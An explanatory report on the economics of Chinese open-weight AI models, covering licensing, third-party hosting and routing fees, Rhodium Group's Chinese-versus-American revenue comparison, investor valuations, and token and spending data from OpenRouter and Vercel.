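# Why Open-Weight Chinese AI Models Gain Users but Little Revenue

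## How an open-weight model is released, hosted and paid for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run, subject to any conditions in its license. Since 2025, Chinese companies have published most of the strongest ones. In 2026 these Chinese models accounted for a large share of the traffic on public model platforms, yet their makers earned about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic earned, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Part of the reason is that when someone pays to use an open-weight model, the money often goes to a company that had no part in training it.

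### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A large language model is essentially a list of billions or trillions of numbers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. Their final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. The company that trains a model (the lab) stores them in a set of files and has to decide who gets a copy.

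Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, never receive the files that make up the model. They send requests to servers run by the lab or its authorized partners and get answers back. With an open-weight model, the lab posts the files on a public site such as Hugging Face. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without the lab's app, adapt it, and keep their own data in house. Nobody has to report their use, so total use is hard to count. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that no central source has complete data, only partial signs such as downloads and the traffic at particular services.

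"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. So when Chinese founders and officials speak of open-source AI, they nearly always mean open weights. The difference hardly affects revenue, because a company selling access to someone else's model needs the weights but not the training data.

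Six Chinese companies matter most here. DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI, a startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, whose models specialize in coding and long tasks that use software tools, raised $619 million by listing in Hong Kong, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models and is also China's leading cloud provider. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sells access to its main models without releasing their weights.

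### Tokens, ARR and gross margin

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every request takes computing power. Customers' software usually sends requests through an interface called an API, and sellers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word. They count the tokens in both the request and the answer and quote a price per million, usually with separate rates for input and output. By Luong's figures, a million tokens in January 2026 cost $1.20 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (a blend of the input and output rates), although the two models had the same score on a composite index of ability. At those prices, Moonshot would have earned about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue for the same number of tokens, even if every customer had paid Moonshot directly.

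Labs often state their revenue as ARR, annual recurring revenue, which here usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A lab that took in $10 million in June has an ARR of $120 million, even if it took in only $40 million over the previous eleven months. When a business is growing fast, its ARR is much higher than its revenue for the past year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.6 billion, which annualizes to $46 billion. The company took in about $19.7 billion over the twelve months to June.

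Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If a lab charges $1.00 per million tokens and spends 60 cents on the machines and electricity to produce them, its gross margin is 40%. If another company offers the same model at 80 cents and the lab matches that price, the margin drops to 25%. The lab also has to cover the cost of training from this margin. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026. To earn that back, a lab would have to sell 500 trillion tokens at a margin of 40 cents per million, or twice as many at 20 cents. The competing company has no training cost to recover because it didn't train the model.

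### Where one dollar goes

When a customer buys access to Kimi directly from Moonshot, Moonshot receives the payment and pays for inference out of it. Direct sales of closed models work the same way. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions. According to Rijo, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses equalled 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

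The customer might instead use a routing platform, a service that offers a choice of models and hosts and passes each request to one of them. OpenRouter, one of the largest, charges its fee when the customer buys credits, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In late 2025 it put the fee at 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents. For each request, OpenRouter then deducts the host's list price from the credits, without markup, and that money goes to the host that handled the request. The network company Cloudflare runs a similar service and charges 5%, so $100 of credits costs $105, according to its *Unified Billing*.

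An open-weight model may have many hosts. The customer can ask OpenRouter to favor the cheapest, and if one host returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next. The lab may be one of the hosts and earn money from the requests it serves. If a third-party host serves the request, the lab gets nothing unless the two have agreed on a revenue share, in which the host pays the lab a percentage. In *China AI System #4*, leonliao stresses that publishing weights does not by itself create such an agreement, and that developers often pay for a stable, working service, whoever trained the model. By contrast, a router can send a request for a closed model only to the lab or one of its partners, and the lab earns something either way.

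Large companies often prefer to buy from the cloud provider they already use. Microsoft divides the models in its cloud catalog into two groups. It hosts and sells the first group itself, under its own billing and product terms. Kimi K2 Thinking joined this group in December 2025, according to Microsoft's announcement (Savage, 2025). Customers pay Microsoft for these models, and whether Moonshot receives any of that money depends on its contract with Microsoft. The second group consists of partners' models, such as Claude, which Microsoft bills through a marketplace. Third-party hosts can also sell access to models through a cloud. Fireworks, for example, serves Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax models by the token on Microsoft's platform, so two companies can have a claim on the customer's payment before the lab does.

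Customers use third-party hosts for trust as well as convenience. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* quotes Airbnb's statement to CNBC that it makes limited use of Chinese open-weight models, and only through certified providers based in the United States. A customer with that rule cannot buy directly from a lab in Beijing, even if the lab charges less.

Anthropic's share prospectus documents how a closed model is sold through cloud platforms. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, relays Reuters' reading that about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, 47% of its revenue, came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution. Anthropic therefore paid roughly 16 cents on each dollar of these sales and kept the other 84, because nobody can offer Claude without its consent.

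Finally, a company can download the weights and run them on its own servers or rented ones. Microsoft bills such rentals by the machine hour, regardless of the number of tokens. The company's money goes to chip makers, power companies, landlords and engineers. The lab receives nothing and may not know that the customer exists. Closed models don't offer this option. Running a model this way is not easy, though. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, high infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%. This probably helps the companies that host open models.

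A lab's capture share is the fraction of customers' spending on its models that reaches the lab. If customers spend $100 on a lab's models, and the lab receives $15 through its own API and $5 in revenue share from hosts, its capture share is 20%. Based on the prospectus figures, Anthropic's capture share was about 92% in 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through partners differently. Anthropic books a $100 cloud sale as $100 of revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Axios's source thought OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10%. The $351 million in fees is within that range, at just under 8% of 2025 revenue. This difference is far too small to matter for a tenfold gap.

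### What the licenses allow

Once a lab has published a model's weights, the license is its only legal control over the companies that host the model. Many Chinese releases in 2025 used licenses that gave up almost all of that control. DeepSeek released R1 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT license, while Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which also grants the right to use any patents involved. Both licenses allow anyone to use, change, redistribute and sell the model.

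Other licenses are permissive up to a threshold. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT license whose only added requirement was that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue credit the model. Meinhardt and colleagues report that some critics found even this contrary to the spirit of open source. A similar clause could require companies above the threshold to pay or negotiate. It would exempt small developers and apply to the large hosts, which have money to share.

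The strictest licenses let anyone download the weights but require the lab's permission for commercial use. Some versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in 2024, came close to this, with licenses limited to research. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how labs moved away from such terms during 2025, as the success of permissive releases put pressure on other labs. A lab can return to stricter terms with its next model, but it has no practical way to recall copies of the last one.

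### Why publish the weights at all

In March 2024, before Kimi was open-weight, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told an interviewer that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" for its owner, and that laggards might do it to stir things up. In August 2025, after Moonshot had published Kimi K2, Yang called the decision to open-source a mixture of technical belief and market tactics. Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for the Indian think tank Takshashila, quote both interviews.

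The labs mostly talk about reach. Yang's example was a startup that trains a specialized legal assistant on top of K2, a customer Moonshot might otherwise never find. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gives the most plainly commercial reason, which is that free models create demand for inference and Alibaba rents out the machines. He has also said that companies with only a model to sell struggle to make money from open source. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with the path of the dollar described above. Meinhardt and colleagues found in late 2025 that the labs were counting on large user bases to lead people to other, paid products, and thought it still unclear how lucrative that would be.

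Improvements by outside developers are a weaker reason to publish weights than they seem. Yang said that publishing weights does not help to improve the base model, although researchers at the labs argue that wide access sustains a community that produces further progress. The benefit to the labs as a group is clearer. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that Chinese labs avoid duplicate work by building on one another's published models, and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese lab 01.AI, compares the arrangement to a study group. But a lab that withheld its own weights could still learn from the others' models, so the benefit to the group does not fully explain why any one lab publishes.

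The explanation that labs release open-weight models to push down rivals' prices comes mainly from outside analysts, apart from Yang's remark about laggards. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that a free model, if it is good enough for most commercial work, limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge and so deprives their next generation of research of funding. They concede that the American labs still have meaningful pricing power. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew nearly fifteenfold in the year to June 2026, so if the aim was to deprive it of research funding, it has not worked so far. Meanwhile, the lab that releases a model immediately faces the same pressure on its own prices from the companies that host that model.

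Analysts disagree most about whether a shortage of computing power explains why Chinese labs publish their weights. US export controls have limited the labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that the labs "talk about it all the time", and that published weights let them draw on hardware other companies have paid for. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked capacity, while promising to release the weights within days. Kotasthane and colleagues reject shortage as the main reason. They cite reports of idle inference capacity at Chinese clouds, and observe that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also publishes the most. Alibaba's example shows that a company can have other reasons to publish, but it is weak evidence about Moonshot, which has no cloud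 business to support. For a startup in that position, Chan's account seems more plausible. However, when other companies supply the hardware, they also collect the users' payments.

The Chinese government encourages open-source AI indirectly. Its plans have promoted open source in AI since 2017, and Xi Jinping repeated the theme in Shanghai in July 2026. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that government help has mostly gone into creating favorable conditions. Kotasthane and colleagues mention provincial vouchers for 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training, and Luong reports subsidies for users' access to models, in a market where customers are less willing to pay for software. The encouragement may not last. In July 2026, Chinese regulators were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able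 to download Chinese weights freely, according to a Financial Times report that Kotasthane and colleagues cite.

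## Rhodium Group's count of Chinese and American AI revenue

The one-tenth figure comes from *Examining China's AI Financing*, a Rhodium Group report by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright published on September 17, 2026. It mainly examines how Chinese AI companies pay for their expansion and how long they could keep it up if the stock market cooled. Revenue is one source of funding, but in both China and the United States it falls far short of what the companies are spending. Tian and Wright expect thirteen Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. They put American spending on data centers at around $800 billion.

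The thirteen companies are Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three big telecom companies, four data center operators, and the labs Z.ai and MiniMax. The revenue comparison covers a different group, the seven developers listed in ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Only Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are in both groups. The other four developers are ByteDance, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the short-video company Kuaishou. ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek are private, so their figures presumably come from press reports and from what the companies have told investors.

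The revenue figures, valuations and remarks on licensing below come from ifeng and two longer Chinese accounts of the report, Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026) and *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

| Company | ARR, $ billion (approximate) | Month |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | July |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | August |
| Z.ai | 1.6 | August |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | between March and August |
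| MiniMax | 0.8 | probably August |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | between March and August |
| Kuaishou | 0.4 (the remainder) | probably March |
| **Seven Chinese companies** | **10.7** | |
| OpenAI | 40 | August |
| Anthropic | 65 | July |
| **Two American companies** | **105** | |

The American revenue figure, 105, is 9.8 times the Chinese figure of 10.7. Anthropic alone earned about six times as much as the seven Chinese companies together. The gap in revenue is wider than the gap in investment, since American investment is a little under six times Chinese investment.

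Some coverage gives slightly different numbers. China Money Network leaves out Kuaishou and lists Z.ai at $1.8 billion, which it says the company disclosed to investors. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* also counts six companies. With the higher figure for Z.ai, the six companies total $10.5 billion, and the ratio is exactly 10.

### Months, definitions and cloud sales

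The choice of month matters most for Z.ai, whose ARR was $74 million in January and $1.6 billion in August. *China's Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR* (Cheng) gives the July figure as $1 billion, which means ARR rose 60% in one month. If Rhodium Group had used July for Z.ai, the Chinese total would have been $10.1 billion and the ratio 10.4. Z.ai's revenue in all of 2025 was $106 million, according to Fortune (2026).

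Multiplying one month's revenue by twelve also assumes that the other months will match it. The result is a cautious forecast for a company that keeps growing, but it can be much too high for one whose sales jump when it releases a model and fall when a rival releases a better one. Customers who buy tokens can usually leave whenever they like, so this revenue is less dependable than the word "recurring" implies. The American companies have the same problem. According to Ramp spending data cited by Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of customers. Their revenue would fall noticeably if a few large customers switched to cheaper models.

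The companies also count different things as AI revenue. According to EconoTimes, a minor outlet, the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba include cloud computing and other related businesses. If that is right, they overstate what the two companies earn from models. Z.ai's $1.6 billion covers only what it calls model-as-a-service (access to models on its servers), so it leaves out any other work for companies and government bodies. Tencent isn't in the table, although it says AI helped raise its advertising revenue by 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but takes in less than 1 million yuan a day, or at most about $54 million a year, so nearly all of ByteDance's $4 billion must come from something else.

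The American side of the table is also incomplete, because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the entire generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. OpenAI and Anthropic account for all but about $95 billion of that. Part of the remainder belongs to other American companies, so a full national comparison would probably show a larger gap.

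How companies book sales through cloud partners affects the ratio less. Anthropic books these sales in full, while OpenAI books only its own share, which The Decoder puts at 20% for sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Based on the estimate from Axios's source, applying OpenAI's method to Anthropic would lower the ratio from 9.8 to between 9.2 and 9.4. Counting OpenAI's Azure sales in full would raise it.

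### Anthropic's filing and later figures

Anthropic's securities filing provides a check on the $65 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives revenue of $17 billion for July through September, an annual rate of $68 billion. You and Bye date the $65 billion to the end of July. If July brought in a twelfth of that, $5.4 billion, then August and September must have averaged $5.8 billion each, an annual rate of about $70 billion. That increase is plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

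The second-quarter figures are also consistent. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), close to the $46 billion implied by its revenue for the full quarter.

In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calls the two companies' reporting "an ARR accounting arms race" and doubts that either company's numbers would survive a proper audit. This now looks too harsh on Anthropic, at least about the size of its number. Anthropic's filing itself counts cloud sales in full, as *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out, so it doesn't settle whether the company should count them that way. OpenAI's $40 billion is harder to test because there is no prospectus to compare it with. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the company would not go public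 in 2026.

Anthropic has grown since Rhodium Group's count, reaching $80 billion in annualized revenue at the end of October, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. If OpenAI had stayed at $40 billion, the seven Chinese companies would have needed $12.2 billion by then to keep the ratio at 9.8. That is $1.5 billion more than in the table, and Z.ai alone added $0.6 billion between July and August. Comparing Anthropic's October figure with the Chinese companies' summer figures therefore doesn't show that the gap had widened.

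Cynthia Zhang, founding partner of the venture capital firm FutureX Capital, expects Chinese developers' sales to keep growing quickly but not to reach the American companies' scale soon. She told Yicai Global in October that closed models may lose revenue as open ones gain it (*Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*). Revenue at Anthropic, which sells closed models, has kept growing so far, although its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

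### How much comes from open-weight models

None of these corrections moves the ratio far from ten. But the ratio does not measure what open-weight models earn, because the largest share of the Chinese total, 37%, belongs to ByteDance, whose main models are closed. Kuaishou's entry is also a poor fit, since it appears to come from Kling, a video generator.

Taking out both leaves $6.3 billion, about a seventeenth of the American total. This still includes everything Rhodium Group attributed to Alibaba, which may include a good deal of cloud revenue. The American total is 27 times the combined ARR of the four startups (Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek), which was $3.9 billion. Not all of the startups' revenue comes from open-weight language models, since MiniMax also sells consumer products that work with images, sound and video. Chinese companies probably earned about $4 billion to $6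 billion a year from models that anyone can download, plus whatever Z.ai earns outside its model service.

Open weights can't explain this whole gap. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, yet its ARR was only a tenth of OpenAI's and a sixteenth of Anthropic's. Something else must hold down its revenue, and may well hold down the other companies' revenue. One possible cause is Chinese customers' reluctance to pay. Several of the companies in the table earn most of their revenue abroad. Overseas sales made up 61% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026, more than half of Moonshot's since late 2025, and 75% of Kling's ARR in March.

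According to Huxiu, Rhodium Group says third-party cloud platforms hosting Chinese open-weight models generally pay the labs no license fee, so the labs' ARR excludes those platforms' sales.

One of these hosts, Fireworks AI, is a California company that runs Chinese open-weight models for big foreign customers. According to Zhang, its annualized revenue has passed $1 billion, which is about the same as Moonshot's and twice DeepSeek's. But even if all of that money had gone to Chinese labs, the ratio of American to Chinese revenue would have fallen only from 9.8 to 9.0. To halve the ratio, the labs would need another $10.7 billion a year, roughly ten times Fireworks' revenue.

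Revenue-share deals with hosts, such as the one Moonshot is seeking from American clouds, would bring some of this money back. Rhodium Group notes that a revenue share from a Chinese host only moves money from one Chinese company to another. A payment from Alibaba's cloud to Moonshot, for example, would raise Moonshot's revenue but not the Chinese total. Only customers abroad or new customers in China can raise that total. A lab that depends more on foreign customers also stands to lose more from a political dispute.

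### What investors are paying for

In 2025 Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors, stock market listings and later share sales. That is almost seven times their combined ARR, and more than 60% of the 282 billion yuan of equity invested in the whole Chinese AI sector by August 21, according to ifeng.

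Z.ai's fundraising grew quickly. It raised about 4 billion yuan when it listed in Hong Kong in January and about 27 billion yuan in a share sale in July. In September, after the period Rhodium Group counted, it raised another $5 billion by selling new shares and convertible bonds.

The startups sell shares because they have few other ways to raise money. They lack the cash flow of Alibaba or Tencent and have few buildings or machines that a bank would accept as collateral. State funds prefer hardware. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of the equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Model companies have depended mainly on private capital, and Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips even if it becomes more aggressive.

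Chinese AI startups still raise little money by American standards. Global Neighbours reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, all Chinese AI startups raised about $16 billion, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion. The two totals come from different datasets, but they suggest that the funding gap is about as wide as the revenue gap.

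However, investors value the Chinese startups more highly relative to their revenue than the American ones. Rhodium Group divided each company's valuation by its ARR and got 163 for DeepSeek, 50 for Moonshot, 46 for Z.ai, 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic.

These multiples, like the ARR figures, depend heavily on their dates. OpenAI's multiple of 34 matches its March valuation of $852 billion divided by the $25 billion ARR that The Decoder gives. Using the $40 billion ARR in Rhodium Group's own table would give 21. Anthropic's multiple of 21 is close to the $965 billion valuation in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* divided by Anthropic's May revenue rate of $47 billion. Sacra's later figures, a valuation of $1.5 trillion and an ARR of $80 billion, give 19.

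Z.ai's multiple has fluctuated much more. At times before mid-July, its market value exceeded $127 billion, or about 127 times its July ARR. Then Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days.

DeepSeek's multiple of 163 deserves the most caution. In August the company was seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Rhodium Group probably used this valuation, which DeepSeek was asking for in a funding round it had not yet completed. If so, the multiple implies an ARR of about $450 million, slightly less than the rounded figure in the table.

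At Anthropic's multiple of 21 times ARR, Moonshot would need an ARR of $2.4 billion to justify its $50 billion valuation, and Z.ai would need about $3.5 billion. Each figure is a little over twice the company's ARR in the summer, and Z.ai would reach its figure with two more months like August. Investors in these two companies may simply be assuming that sales through the labs' own services will keep growing fast. DeepSeek would also need about $3.5 billion, which is nearly eight times its ARR.

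Huxiu attributes the high valuation multiples to a different assumption, that the labs will increasingly recover the value now spread among cloud platforms, developers and applications, which could happen through contracts with companies, subscriptions or revenue shares. This is a stronger assumption than fast growth, because customers or hosts would have to start paying the labs for something they can now get without paying them. Hosts that already have a model under a permissive license have little reason to agree. The Chinese labs also have lower gross margins than Anthropic, so the same revenue leaves them less to pay for research. Z.ai is valued at about 177 times its annual gross profit, and Anthropic at about 32 times.

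Private investors may not need either assumption to come true if they can sell their shares first. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, and by early September the company had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Huxiu argues that Moonshot's private backers were pricing in what a listing would fetch. Wright told CNBC that China's leading labs would depend heavily on a strong stock market. If share prices fell before revenue caught up, the labs would have trouble paying for their next models, even if many people were using the current ones.

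## Traffic and spending on OpenRouter and Vercel

Much of the evidence that Chinese models are gaining users comes from OpenRouter, a routing platform that publishes weekly token counts for the models its customers choose. In one week of November 2025, OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens, and only one of its nine most-used models, MiniMax M2, was Chinese. A year later, the weekly total was almost thirty times as high and six of the top nine models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

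### Weekly traffic on OpenRouter

By December 6, 2026, Chinese models had led American ones in call volume for 32 weeks in a row. The table starts with September figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and October figures from the state-run Global Times, in Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). The figures for the last two weeks come from Liu's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026) and *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026).

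| Week in 2026 | All tokens, trillion | Top-ranked Chinese models | Top-ranked American models | Chinese models' share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |
| November 23–29 | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 | 66% |
| November 30–December 6 | 235 | 135.4 | 21.3 | 58% |

The November and December counts cover only the nine or ten most-used models, and the earlier counts appear to as well. In the week to November 29, the Chinese models in the top ten handled nine times as many tokens as the American ones, but models outside the top ten handled another 68 trillion. Even if all of those models were American, Chinese models would still have handled almost twice as many tokens as American ones.

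The American models in the ranking handled between 18 and 22 trillion tokens in each of these weeks, while total traffic almost doubled. So the Chinese models seem to have grown mostly by attracting new traffic. Nearly all of the late-November jump came from DeepSeek and Tencent. One DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 100 trillion tokens in the week to November 29, about 40% of all traffic on the platform. Its traffic fell by 14 trillion tokens the following week.

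American companies account for part of the growth. By July, Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, three times their share in mid-January, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Xu's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, which relays CNBC, gives lower figures for the same customers, with the share staying above 30% from early February and peaking at 46%. The difference presumably comes from how customers or models are classified. Both series start below 10% in early 2025, so the share clearly rose, though its level is uncertain.

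Tokens are a poor measure of how many people use a model. OpenRouter also counts text requests, and Liu reports that four American labs received 46.9% of them in the week to December 6, compared with 43.9% for four Chinese labs. DeepSeek came first with 30.6%, followed by OpenAI and Google. The platform handled 8.16 billion requests that week, averaging about 29,000 tokens each, up from roughly 6,000 a year earlier. Software agents are probably the main reason for the increase, since an agent working on a program may resend its instructions, the relevant files and the history of its work at every step. At that average, one developer whose agent makes 1,000 requests overnight uses 29 million tokens.

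Not all open-weight models are Chinese. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as one of three American models in the top nine in mid-November, and Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that open-weight models from all countries accounted for 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify in late August.

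### Spending on Vercel

The web-hosting company Vercel runs a routing platform called AI Gateway and estimates spending as well as tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 29% of the gateway's tokens and just under 4% of its spending in June 2026. The July figures below come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

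| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price as a multiple of the open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

Suppose that Vercel's customers bought 100 million tokens in August for $100. They would have spent $14 on 56 million open-weight tokens, or 25 cents per million. They would have spent the other $86 on 44 million closed-model tokens, or $1.95 per million, which is 7.8 times the open-weight price.

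The gap between the labs' share of tokens and their share of spending is a price effect, and it appears even when the labs serve their own models. Vercel's open-weight shares for June and July count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and exclude their models when third parties host them. (The August report probably does the same, since it repeats the July share of 36%.) In June, these four labs had 29% of the tokens but less than 4% of the spending. Vercel's "closed" category also includes some open-weight tokens, from other developers' models and from third-party hosts. These probably lower the average closed price, so the true price gap may be a little wider.

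The AI-assistant startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and cut its inference costs by 90%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). All of that traffic would appear in DeepSeek's token count, but DeepSeek would receive at most $10 for every $100 Lindy had been paying, and it would receive that much only if it served every request itself.

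OpenRouter, an intermediary, also earns less when a customer picks a cheaper model, because its fee is a percentage of what the customer spends. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60%.

Multiplying the open-weight tokens by the closed price would overstate lost revenue, though, since customers bought many of those tokens because they were cheap. Vercel values every request at the lab's published list price, so its spending figures don't reflect discounts such as Anthropic's.

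### Price per token and price per task

The 7.8 multiple compares averages across different kinds of work. Vercel's customers send high-volume work to cheap models and keep using expensive ones where mistakes matter more. In coding, the gateway's largest use by tokens, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of July's volume, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Some closed models are also cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, which accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added in July, costs about a sixth of the gateway's average price per token. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs a sixteenth of the average.

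OpenRouter's data on spending by task shows a similar pattern. Writing code accounts for 16.2% of all spending on the platform, and in mid-November Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of that, according to Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. Claude Opus 5.5 handled only about 3% of the platform's tokens that week, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 31% of the tokens and accounted for 5.2% of the spending on code. This comparison is rough because the token shares cover all tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in spending on code with 10.1%, ahead of every Google and OpenAI model.

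Kimi's place in that ranking fits Vercel's July figures, when the open-weight share of spending more than doubled. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the increase. Their newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token and still attracted substantial traffic. So a lab that lets anyone download its weights can still charge more than DeepSeek, at least in the weeks after a release. DeepSeek raised its own API prices in mid-August, as Chu notes, and its OpenRouter traffic kept growing into the autumn.

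Price per token can mislead when one model needs far more tokens than another for the same job. Rhodium Group therefore compares the cost of a standardized task, which is $0.04 to $0.50 with most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 with the top tier of Claude, or 4 to 100 times as much. Other comparisons fall toward the lower end of that range. Justin Summerville, who works on data and analysis at OpenRouter, told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the American models 2.5 to 10 times as expensive. Xu reports that GLM 5.2 scored within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a widely followed test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

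Customers on Vercel still spent more on Opus 4.8 than on any other model in July, although they can switch models by changing one line of code. If they cared only about the scores, Opus 4.8 should have lost most of its sales. Vercel's explanation is that customers first decide how capable a model the task needs, then choose by price among models at that level. This seems right for July, but it also implies that each strong open-weight release makes cheaper models capable of more of the expensive work.

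American labs' revenue on the gateway still kept growing. Total spending rose 37% in July, and open-weight spending roughly tripled from a much lower base, so spending on everything else must have risen by about 30%.

### What the platforms leave out

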